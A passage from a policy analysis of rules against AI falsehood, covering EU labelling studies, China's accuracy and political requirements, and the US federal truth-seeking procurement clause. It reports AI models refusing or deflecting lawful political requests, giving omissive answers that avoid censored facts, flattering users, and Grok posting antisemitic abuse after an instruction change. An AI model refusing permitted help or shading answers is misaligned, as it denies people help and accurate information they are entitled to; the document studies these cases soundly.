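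These experiments used verdicts on whether content was true, whereas Article 50 labels concern whether AI made it. A missing AI label suggests at most that a person made the content, which is a weaker endorsement than a fact-checker's apparent approval. The risk is greatest for photographs and recordings, which people believe largely because they seem authentic. Platforms could reduce it by telling people that labels can be missing or wrong. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026), a paper on using simulations to improve behavioural experiments, includes a design for testing this. All respondents imagine a platform that automatically labels AI content, but only half are told that it misses some AI content and mislabels some human work. Both groups then rate the same four posts for accuracy and say how willing they would be to share or verify them. Results from real readers would help decide whether such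 a notice should accompany the EU icon.

### When the label lowers belief in true statements

An origin label can also make people distrust true content that carries it. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. People rated headlines labeled "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. A "False" label had about three times the effect. Participants had assumed that an AI wrote the whole headline without supervision, which suggests that a label explaining what the AI did would cause less distrust.

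Even a small effect matters if most labelled material is true. Suppose 900 of 1,000 labelled articles are true, one person reads each article, and the label lowers each reader's chance of believing the article by 3 percentage points. On average, the label prevents 3 people from believing something false and 27 from believing something true.

Earlier studies had mixed results on whether AI labels lower belief. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) suggests this may be partly because those studies relied on people who volunteer for online surveys. The 2025 study instead used a random sample of 3,861 British adults, who read a news article about a proposed policy. The half who saw a label attributing the article to AI rated it as less accurate than the others did. The label also made readers less interested in the policy, but it didn't change their support for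 the policy or make them more worried about misinformation in general.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an American experiment in which 1,601 people read an AI-written argument about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI had written it, some were told that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. The arguments moved opinion by 9.74 percentage points on average. More than 90 percent of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to persuasion, perceived accuracy or willingness to share.

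The label's wording may explain part of the conflict. "Expert AI" sounds more competent than "AI-generated", which people took to mean unsupervised. The kind of content matters too, because readers can judge an argument by the reasons it gives, but they can't check a bare headline without leaving the page, so they fall back on what they think of its source. In the two experiments that measured attitudes to a policy, the label had no significant effect on those attitudes. A label would therefore do little to hinder a politician who wants to persuade voters with AI-written arguments.

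Labels on deepfakes seem to have a similar weakness. In three experiments, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026, *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*) showed several hundred people a fake video of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Many who had read a warning that the video was fake still relied on it when judging the person's guilt, including some who believed the warning. The label required by Article 50 may therefore leave much of the damage to a victim's reputation in place. The victim may also need to have the video removed, and according to the code, labelling doesn't exempt anyone from other laws.

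A label's design affects whether people notice and trust it, but doesn't necessarily change what they do with the post. Gamage and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Synthetic Content*, randomly assigned 911 people to see either no label or one of ten designs that varied in colour, position, tone and detail. Labels made people more likely to think that a post came from AI, and trust in the label varied with its design. Labels made little difference to people's willingness to like, comment on or share the posts.

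Telling people that they are talking to a machine can have a much larger effect. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) studied sales calls by a Chinese financial company to more than 6,200 customers. When customers weren't told they were talking to a chatbot, it sold as much as skilled employees did. When it disclosed this at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80 percent, partly because customers thought it less knowledgeable and hung up sooner. The label may have deprived customers of a good offer, or it may have protected them from a salesperson they would never have chosen to listen to. Either way, the company had a strong reason not to disclose, so voluntary disclosure is unlikely to work in sales.

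Readers' distrust of AI-labelled articles may lead news sites to have a competent person check each article, which Article 50 accepts instead of a label. The check may catch errors that a label would have left in place. It could also become a formality, since the code requires signatories to document their review procedures but not each review.

### Warnings inside chatbots

Article 50 leaves it to the provider whether to warn users about errors, and providers have been warning them less. In *A longitudinal analysis of declining medical safety messaging in generative AI models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) gave successive generations of models 500 medical questions and 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and pictures of skin conditions. They then searched the answers for disclaimers, such as a statement that the model was not a doctor. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3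 percent in 2022 to 0.97 percent in 2025 for the written questions, and from 19.6 percent in 2023 to 1.05 percent in 2025 for the images. The study examined only the answers, not fixed notices elsewhere on the screen.

Whether patients are worse off depends on what the lost warnings had achieved, and experiments on this have had mixed results. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar and colleagues (2024) had 419 people rate answers to questions, some correct and others containing minor or major hallucinations. A warning about possible inaccuracies lowered belief in the hallucinations without significantly lowering belief in the correct answers. This is a better result than Clayton and colleagues got from their general warning about social media. One possible reason is that the warning made people read more closely, and a full answer gives a careful reader more information to judge by than a headline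 does.

The results in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) were less hopeful. Four hundred people answered logic questions or estimated quantities from pictures, saw a model's advice, and could then change their answers. Some advice carried a disclaimer, some had uncertain passages highlighted, and some left the user to work out the answer. These measures reduced reliance on wrong advice, but they generally didn't make people better at deciding when to follow the model. Someone who rejects more advice, right or wrong, avoids some errors but loses some correct answers, just as a model does when it refuses more questions.

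Neither experiment measured whether a warning sends people to another source, and ordinary behaviour gives little reason to expect that it does. Şimşek (2026), in *Safeguarding Access to Reliable Information in the Age of AI*, cites evidence that people are nearly twice as likely to follow a link to a source when Google shows no AI Overview. The comparison doesn't test a warning, and some people don't click because the summary has already told them what they needed. But it does mean that AI summaries have made people less likely to open sources, which is what a warning to "check important information" is meant to encourage.

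Warnings may also lose their effect as users get used to them. Most of these experiments lasted minutes, but a daily chatbot user may see the same notice thousands of times. A warning under every answer also doesn't help users tell which answers are wrong. It may still protect the provider in court, or against a charge of deceiving consumers, so a company can have a legal reason to display a notice that no longer affects anyone.

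### The case for labels, and better ones

The strongest evidence for labels concerns those that judge specific claims. *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) combined data from 21 experiments on 14,133 participants. Warnings reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6 percent and sharing by 24.7 percent. Even among people with the least trust in fact-checkers, belief fell by 12.9 percent. Such labels help when they are accurate and cover enough of the falsehoods, but this is expensive because someone has to check each claim.

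Origin labels have a justification that doesn't depend on whether they make people's beliefs more accurate. People may want to know whether they are confiding in a machine, or whether a politician really spoke the words in a recording. Şimşek starts from the right to seek and receive information in Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and observes that information is becoming more abundant while assurances of where it comes from are declining. A right to know the source doesn't follow automatically from that article, but the sales calls show that the source matters a great deal to people. Kovalchuk (2026) argues in *Can the EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?* that the rules can improve transparency and accountability but can't by themselves protect European democracies from foreign interference and other threats.

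An origin label would do less harm if it explained what the AI had done. Readers who learn that a newspaper used AI only to translate a reporter's article have less reason to imagine an unsupervised machine. WITNESS, a human-rights group that works with video evidence, urged the drafters in its *Input to the Second Draft of the First Code of Practice* (2026) to keep the icon interactive and provide more context about flagged content. The European Commission's March draft (2026) also mentioned promising research on labels with a second layer of detail. The final code encourages this layer but does not require it, and many readers would probably never open it. The words "generated" and "modified" on the icon itself therefore matter, although neither indicates whether anyone checked the facts.

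A more useful label for chatbots would show how likely each answer is to be wrong. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are false and a user has time to check 20. With the same warning under every answer, the user has to choose at random and will find 2 errors on average. If the system instead marks its 20 least reliable answers, and these include 7 of the errors, the user can find all 7 by checking the marked answers.

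Several experiments support telling users when an AI's answer is uncertain. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare cars using an AI search tool that sometimes gave wrong figures. Colouring the figures according to the model's confidence made users much more likely to spot the errors. Wording can also help. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with a fictional AI search engine. When its answers used first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more questions right. The impersonal "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

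Kalai and colleagues found that leading models are overconfident, so labels based on a model's confidence would overstate its reliability. An unmarked answer from such a model could mislead readers more than an answer under a general warning. A regulator could require the provider to show that about 90 percent of the answers marked as 90 percent reliable are right. The provider would have to show this separately for subjects such as medicine and law, because good results on easy questions can hide poor ones elsewhere.

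Having an AI check each claim raises the same difficulty. DeVerna and colleagues (2024) tested this with 2,159 Americans, some of whom saw ChatGPT's fact-checks beside 40 political headlines. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reuses the data, reports that ChatGPT 3.5 recognised 90 percent of the false headlines but labelled 20 percent of the true ones false and gave an uncertain verdict on another 65 percent. The fact-checks didn't make people significantly better at telling true headlines from false ones. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT labelled them false, and they believed false ones more when its verdict was uncertain. Current models are much more accurate, but a provider should still have to report how often its checker labels true statements false, because ChatGPT 3.5 would have looked excellent if judged only on the falsehoods it caught.

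Based on the results of Pennycook and colleagues, a search assistant could show whether each claim matches its cited source, conflicts with it or has not been checked, so that readers don't mistake an unchecked claim for an approved one.

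## China's accuracy requirement for generated content

In April 2023, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), proposed legally requiring AI providers to ensure that their output is accurate. Labeling rules, by contrast, leave readers to judge whether a statement is true. The final rules, in force since August 2023, kept the idea but weakened it considerably.

### From "true and accurate" to "effective measures"

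The table compares the draft, as translated in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), with the final text in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final version, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Generated content | "Shall be true and accurate" | Providers must take "effective measures" to increase accuracy and reliability |
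| Training data | Providers must ensure that it is accurate | Providers must take "effective measures" to make it more accurate |
| Forbidden falsehoods | "False information" | "Fake and harmful information" |
| Political content | Must reflect socialist core values; no subversion or separatism | Much the same, plus no harm to the nation's image |
| After a violation | Filter the content and retrain the model within three months | Stop the content, correct the model and report to the authorities; no fixed deadline |
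| Fines in the measures themselves | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious cases | None, though other laws still apply |

Critics doubted that anyone could comply with the draft. Sun and Zeng (2023), in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, report that companies and lawyers questioned how a provider could guarantee the accuracy of training data taken from the open internet or generated by other AI systems. The newsletter ChinaTalk wrote that Baidu's chatbot was already known for hallucinations and that the technology was "simply not able to fully comply". According to China Policy's *juggling inhibition and incentive in AI*, a legal scholar at Tianjin University thought the draft might be unnecessary because it was so similar to existing rules.

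*China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (Sun and Zeng, 2023) compares the two texts and attributes several of the changes to comments from legal experts and companies such as Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime. It describes the new accuracy clause as a duty of conduct rather than a duty to achieve a result. In Science and Technology Daily's *Providing China's Solution to Generative AI Governance* (2023), Liang Zheng, a policy researcher at Tsinghua University, defended the final version as a more flexible way to deal with an unpredictable technology.

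An absolute duty to be accurate doesn't work. Suppose a chatbot answers 10 million questions a day and gets 99.9 percent of them right. Its provider would break the law 10,000 times a day and could comply fully only by switching it off. Since every provider would always be in breach, officials could also punish whichever one they liked. A duty to take effective measures avoids these problems, and the Hangzhou court applied much the same idea when it cleared a provider that had used accepted techniques. But a provider can satisfy such a duty with efforts that achieve little.

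The political requirements didn't change in this way, so a provider must keep forbidden political content out but only has to try to be accurate.

### Tests before release

A service that could influence public opinion or help people mobilise must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the CAC. The draft would have applied these requirements to every service, and seven Chinese scholars had asked for the narrower scope. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

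*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a national standard that took effect the same month, describes how to assess a model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a translation in 2026.

| What assessors check | Minimum number of questions in the bank | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers avoid 31 listed risks | 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
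| The model refuses what it must refuse | 500 | At least 95% refused |
| The model answers what it must answer | 500 | At most 5% refused |
| The provider works to improve accuracy | None | Documents show that technical measures exist |

The first of the 31 risks is incitement to subvert state power. Another is "false and harmful information", which needs at least 50 test questions. Gross inaccuracy counts as a risk only in sensitive services, such as medical or financial information, and needs 20 questions. In a bank of 2,000 questions, a model could fail all 70 of these and still score 96.5 percent by passing the rest. Refusals have a separate pass mark, so good answers elsewhere can't make up for failing to refuse.

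The standard describes accuracy as agreement with "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". This works for facts like the boiling point of water, but less well for a correct finding that most people don't accept yet.

The limit on refusals is a good idea because it counts withheld answers against the provider, and most rules on AI falsehood lack one. But the questions a model must answer include some on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", and the answers must still avoid the political risks. A provider therefore has to train the model to discuss these subjects acceptably rather than just block them, which could replace some refusals with answers that leave things out.

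The standard also restricts training data. A provider can't use a source if more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". If 60 of the 1,000 articles in a news archive harm the national image, the provider must exclude the whole archive. Factual errors count towards the 5 percent only if they are also harmful. A companion standard on training data has the same mix of aims. CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a translation of the draft, notes that the companion standard counts both preventing disinformation and censoring criticism of Communist Party rule as part of safety.

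China has also required visible or embedded labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video since September 2025. Rules for AI companions followed in July 2026. They forbid content that flatters users excessively or encourages emotional dependence, according to Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026). Flattery is a known side effect of training AI on people's reactions.

### What Chinese models refuse and get wrong

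In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models released between 2023 and 2025. They drew the questions from events the government had censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 2.8 percent of the time.

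The results for false answers were less uniform. Pan and Xu called an answer completely inaccurate if it lacked the key facts. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for OpenAI's models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8 percent, were within the range of OpenAI's models. The automatic scoring agreed with human judges only 83 percent of the time, so small differences between models are unreliable.

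An answer from one Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. That could be an ordinary hallucination. Another model's answer to a question about internet censorship stated that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law, and didn't mention the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. This second answer might well pass a test that checks only for false statements.

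Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested newer models, including Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and varied only the place names and the word for the government. The table shows how often the models refused the requests in English.

| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
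|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, for example, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city but declined to do so for Chinese cities. The Chinese models refused 59.7 percent of requests for help organising people and 32.6 percent of requests that only expressed an opinion. They refused more than half of the organising requests even when the activity supported the government. These refusals withhold help more than facts, so they are better evidence about the political requirements than about the accuracy clause.

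The language of the request also matters. All the models Pan and Xu tested refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models asked in Chinese often deflected instead of refusing, for instance by directing the user to official channels. An inspector who counted only refusals would miss these deflections, which made up 23 percent of the models' political answers in Chinese and 2 percent in English.

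*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a study of how models answer questions about political figures, found that some Chinese companies' models refused more often when the figure was Chinese, but Baidu's Wenxiaoyan showed no clear tendency to do so.

Refusals occasionally extend to subjects unrelated to politics. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about a liquor company whose annual report quotes Xi Jinping. Such refusals were rare, occurring in 18 of 23,736 attempts by Chinese models.

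### How far the rules are the cause

Decades of censorship have removed some subjects from the Chinese text that Chinese models learn from, so these models might behave this way without any AI rule. But American models learn from some of the same text. Fortune (2026) describes a Nature paper in which models including Claude Opus and GPT-4o could reproduce distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media, at rates between 3 and nearly 10 percent. If the text were the main cause, the language of the question should matter more than the model's origin, but Pan and Xu found that origin mattered more.

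Company caution explains another part. The American models also refused more often when a request concerned China, although their developers don't need the CAC's approval to release them. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* likewise found that many major models refuse to write political criticism more often for some countries than for others. Changing the subject of a request from a foreign country to China raised refusals by 23 percentage points in the American models and by 62 in the Chinese ones. If caution affected both groups equally, it would account for a little over a third of the Chinese models' increase. This is only a rough estimate because the two groups differ in many other ways.

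The chatbots' internet traffic provides evidence that some of the withholding is deliberate. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, sent 80 sensitive questions in three scripts to five popular Chinese services and recorded what reached the user's computer. They found filters, separate from the models, that blocked questions, search results and answers. Sometimes a model's nearly complete answer arrived before the service replaced it with an error message.

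The timing is also weak evidence that the rules led to refusals. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in Pan and Xu's study from before the measures took effect, refused least. But it also came from a university, which may explain the difference, and one model can't establish a trend. Pan and Xu caution that their study doesn't prove regulation caused the refusals.

Government pressure is a likely cause of much of the gap, but that pressure comes from the political requirements and from a censorship system older than generative AI. If China repealed the accuracy clause, a provider would still have the same reasons to block a question about Liu Xiaobo. No study isolates the clause's effect.

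### The case for the rules

The measures make the provider responsible, as the producer, for what its system generates. German courts have not yet settled whether providers bear this responsibility. Under the measures, providers must also offer an easy way to complain and publish time limits for their replies, so someone whom a chatbot falsely accuses of fraud at least knows whom to contact.

Officials also point to fraud and rumours. *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, covers a campaign against AI-made false information, impersonation, violent or vulgar content and material that harms minors. By the time of the report, the authorities had removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against over 49,000 accounts. Some of this enforcement surely protected people, since some of the penalised accounts had used cloned faces and voices to impersonate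 public figures.

The total doesn't show that people now see fewer falsehoods. The regulator compiled it, it combines false content with vulgar content, and it would rise if either enforcement or the problem grew. Losses to AI-assisted fraud before and after the campaign would be better evidence. Most of the examples concern what people did with AI tools, so they provide little evidence about whether chatbots answer more accurately.

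Such campaigns can also serve other purposes. In June 2026, China banned 11 online activities to curb rumours and cyberbullying. Zheng (2026) reported in *China bans 11 online activities under tighter rules to curb rumours, cyberbullies* that police had just punished two people for trolling a village official about "gold" earrings.

### When one authority defines and enforces truth

The CAC helped write the measures, and it registers services, audits models and reports on its own campaigns. Evans and colleagues feared that a government might capture a body that judges truth, but the CAC was part of the government from the start.

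Suppose a student asks a registered chatbot who Liu Xiaobo was. A full answer mentions his Nobel Prize and prison sentence, and officials could treat it as harming the nation's image. A false answer goes against the aim of accuracy, but the provider can show documents describing its efforts to reduce errors. Refusing is safest if questions about him are on the list to refuse. The provider will therefore refuse or evade the question even if every official wants chatbots to be accurate. In Pan and Xu's account of the CAC's 2025 campaign, the regulator reported that companies had improved "the accuracy of blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content".

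On most subjects, such as drug doses or train times, the regulator has no reason to prefer a false answer, so the accuracy clause may do some good. The danger is in subjects where the state is a party to the dispute. An independent court could rule that an answer was inaccurate because it left out Liu's imprisonment. Under the measures, a user who notices the omission can complain to the provider, which risks punishment for correcting it, or to the authorities that wanted it left out.

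## The US federal purchasing rule on truth-seeking models

China's measures apply to every provider that offers generative AI to the public, whereas a purchasing rule applies only to companies that want to sell to the government. A company that dislikes the terms can give up the sale. The rule may still change the products that other customers get. If a city buys only low-emission buses, the manufacturer may find it cheaper to build all its buses that way. Whether something similar happens with AI depends largely on which part of the system the government's terms cover. A developer can easily write separate standing instructions for government users, but if the terms cover training, it has to maintain a second model or change the one that everybody uses.

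The United States adopted such a rule on 23 July 2025 with Executive Order 14319, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). The order says the government should hesitate to regulate AI models in the private market. But President Trump encouraged all American companies to join in "rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). A later order, Executive Order 14365, began to extend similar ideas to private sales.

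### The two principles

Under Executive Order 14319, agencies may buy only language models developed according to two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, to prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

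The second principle also forbids developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's output, unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. A vendor can meet this condition by disclosing the model's standing instructions, specifications or test results. The disclosure exception works like a labelling rule, since a developer may build in a political view if it is open about it.

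The order counts distorting facts about race or sex as part of DEI, and it lists critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism as objectionable concepts. One of its examples is an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American Founding Fathers in pictures. Those pictures were historically wrong, so the first principle alone would have covered them.

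The list of concepts is a bigger problem because some of them involve factual claims. In many field experiments, employers have called back fewer applicants with typically Black names than equally qualified applicants with typically white ones. A truthful model's answer to a question about discrimination in hiring would include this finding. A vendor might worry that an official would see the answer as promoting the concept of systemic racism. The order doesn't specify which principle prevails in such a case.

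### From the order to the contracts

In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order. Its guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), requires them to put both principles into new contracts for language models and, where practicable, into existing ones. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures and give staff a way to report violations. National security systems are exempt, though the guidance encourages agencies to apply the principles to them too. The guidance expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

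At a minimum, an agency must request the vendor's acceptable-use policy, a summary of how the model works and was tested, instructions for users, and a channel for complaints. It may also ask for things like the results of the vendor's own bias tests or a list of changes made to comply with foreign regulations. The guidance sets no test that a model must pass. Hickok (2026), writing on the legal site Lawfare, criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

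The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, turned the principles into a contract clause. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), stayed close to the order. A second draft, in June, dropped the reference to DEI but specified where vendors must not embed ideological judgments. According to the law firm Venable (2026), this included the selection of training data, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and standing instructions. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to parts of this draft.

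The final clause took effect on 19 October. The table shows how the terms changed. Its last column is based on Will (2026), *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

| Subject | Order, July 2025 | First draft clause, early 2026 | Final clause, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers | Models "shall be truthful" | "Commercial efforts" to ensure truthful answers | "Reasonable efforts" to make the model answer factually |
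| Partisan judgments | Forbidden unless requested or disclosed | Forbidden, with no exception for disclosure | Wording mostly gone |
| Government tests | None mentioned | Automated tests with undisclosed questions | Automated tests, including for "unsolicited ideological content" |
| Suspension | None mentioned | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Cost of removing the system after termination | Vendor pays | Vendor pays reasonable costs | Vendor pays up to 25% of the order's value |

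The US, like China, has replaced an absolute duty to give factual answers with a duty to try. This weaker duty has the same drawback as China's, but vendors must also report within seven days any material change that makes a model more biased or less truthful. That at least gives the agency a reason to test the model again.

GSA planned to add the clause to its main supply schedules on 6 November and begin formal rulemaking afterward, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Some earlier critics welcomed the final version but still worried about how it would work in practice (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

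The Pentagon followed with a memo dated 20 October (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). In it, the department reminds buyers that compliance is mandatory and supplies templates for tenders and contracts, which each part of the department can adapt to the risk of what it is buying. These steps concern paperwork, and nobody has published a comparison showing whether federal employees now get more accurate answers.

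### Tests of even-handedness

An agency that wants to enforce neutrality has to measure it, and the method affects the result. One method is to ask the public. In 2025 the political scientists Andrew Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer had Americans compare models' answers to 30 political prompts and judge their slant. Across 180,126 comparisons, people, even Democrats, saw nearly all leading models as left-leaning. Hall writes in his essay *AI's Political Architecture* that people rated Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the most left-wing of all. When the researchers instructed models to be more neutral, people saw less slant and were more interested in using the models.

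*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, from CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, proposes a definition based on such surveys. People on each side of an issue say whether an answer represents their view fairly, and the best answer is the one with the highest approval that all sides can reach together. If 80 percent of one side and 40 percent of the other approve of answer A, while 60 percent of each side approve of answer B, then B is more neutral. This is a sensible way to choose between two summaries of the abortion debate, but it doesn't show whether either summary contains a false statement.

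A second approach uses paired prompts. A tester might ask for one essay supporting a higher minimum wage and one opposing it, then check whether the model writes both with the same care. The budget office mentions such pairs as an example of a bias test, and *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) uses them to measure unequal treatment and train models to reduce it.

Developers also run their own tests for political bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* uses open-ended conversations because multiple-choice political quizzes cover only a narrow part of what people ask. It leaves out web search behaviour, which involves separate systems for choosing sources. An assistant could do well on this test and still take most of its political news from one side's websites, so an agency buying a model with web search would need another test.

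### When the evidence favours one side

Equal treatment and truth can conflict when a question has a right answer. Suppose two parties disagree about 100 factual claims, and the evidence supports the first party on 60 of them and the second on 40. A model that is always right sides with the first party 60 times. To side with each party 50 times, it would have to give at least 10 wrong answers. It could instead withhold 20 correct answers that favor the first party, leaving 40 for each side.

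A less accurate model looks more neutral on this measure. If it is right 80 percent of the time whichever party the evidence favours, it sides with the first party on 48 + 8 = 56 claims and with the second on 44. A model that answered at random would side with each on about 50 and appear balanced, although about half its answers would be false. An agency that tracked only this balance would conclude that a model was becoming less neutral as its developer corrected its mistakes.

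David Rozado, who studies political bias in AI, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, best known for research on forecasting, have tried to separate a model's political preferences from its respect for evidence. They describe their approach in *An Integrative Framework for Auditing Political Preferences and Truth-Seeking in AI Systems*, a proposal on the research-funding site Manifund. They point out that the order requires both neutrality and truth-seeking but doesn't specify how to measure them or what to do when they conflict.

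Their framework gives a model one score for viewpoint preference (VP), its tendency to describe some views or people more favourably than others, and one for epistemic integrity (EI), which covers things like recalling facts correctly and judging opposing claims by the same standard. They combine the scores as

ideological bias = VP × (1 − EI).

In an invented example with scores from 0 to 1, a model with a strong preference (0.6) and high integrity (0.9) has a bias of 0.06, while a model with a mild preference (0.2) but low integrity (0.3) has a bias of 0.14. The first model counts as less biased because its preferences are assumed to mostly follow the evidence.

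The formula would be a risky contractual target. A model with no preference has a bias of zero however badly it handles evidence, so the coin-tossing model would get a perfect score. A vendor could reach zero by balancing every answer, which is probably easier than improving the model's reasoning. An agency would do better to look at the two scores separately.

Rozado and Tetlock measure integrity with "turnabout tests", which keep the evidence the same and reverse the politics. Their 2026 study applied these tests to 30 models. In some tests, a model judged a mathematical proof, a piece of code or a CV after learning that its author was left-wing or right-wing. Rozado reports that models favoured left-leaning people only modestly, and that more capable models did so less. In other tests, the material itself was political, such as a research design or a set of figures whose result suited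 one side. The left-leaning bias was larger in these tests and didn't shrink in more capable models. Instructions to be rigorous or to ignore irrelevant political cues reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

The tests with proofs and code are easier to interpret, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on its author's politics. When the tests vary whether a result is politically welcome, some asymmetry may be justified. A careful reader would be more sceptical of a study that finds vaccines cause autism than of an identically designed study that finds they don't, because a great deal of earlier evidence supports the second result. The larger asymmetry could therefore reflect both unfairness and reasonable use of background knowledge, which would need different remedies.

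### What happened when xAI asked for candour

Even when a developer knows what behavior it wants, a general instruction may not produce it. In early July 2025, xAI told Grok's account on the social network X not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was posting antisemitic remarks, praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and withdrew the instruction. It later blamed an update that, among other things, had told Grok to match the tone of the posts it was answering, which xAI said led it to echo extremist users.

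xAI made this choice about two weeks before Trump signed the order, so the order didn't cause it. It's also unclear which sentence led to the abuse, because xAI had changed several things. But xAI had told the model that its claims should be substantiated, and the model produced abuse that no evidence could support. The words "truthful" and "neutral" in a contract are just as general. A vendor that pastes them into a model's instructions can't be sure what the model will do, so the agency should test the changed version before employees use it.

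The ratings that Hall and his colleagues collected suggest a less obvious version of the same problem. Musk had publicly promised an alternative to "woke" AI, yet people in the study rated Grok furthest to the left.

### A buyer's rights and a vendor's incentives

Supporters of the order can argue that the government, like any customer, is entitled to set requirements for what it buys. An agency that uses a model to summarise public comments on a new regulation needs summaries that are fair to both sides, and taxpayers of every party pay for the model. The finding that even Democrats saw a left-wing slant suggests that the complaint is more than partisan. A model's bias can also be changed. Rozado's 2025 report for the Manhattan Institute found that most chatbots leaned left, but that fairly cheap fine-tuning could move a model to the left, the centre or the right.

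Critics can use the same finding. If a model's political slant is easy to change, vendors can change it again after each election, and a later president could keep the clause but name different dogmas. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* argues that true political neutrality is impossible and that developers can only approximate it. Someone therefore has to choose which approximation to use, and under this rule the choice belongs to an official of whichever administration is in office.

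Secret tests strengthen vendors' incentive to please officials. Under the June draft, the government would have had to reveal its test questions only if it penalised a vendor for bias, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements*. Secrecy is useful because it keeps vendors from training their models on the questions. But the final clause also lets the government test for any "other factors" it chooses and suspend a model at any time. A vendor that doesn't know the standard will try to guess what officials dislike, and officials are more likely to notice an answer that criticises the administration than one that flatters it.

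Early in 2026 the government told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. That dispute was about the military's demand to use Anthropic's model for "all lawful purposes" and had nothing to do with this order, but other vendors have probably concluded that they too could lose federal business if they resist the government's demands.

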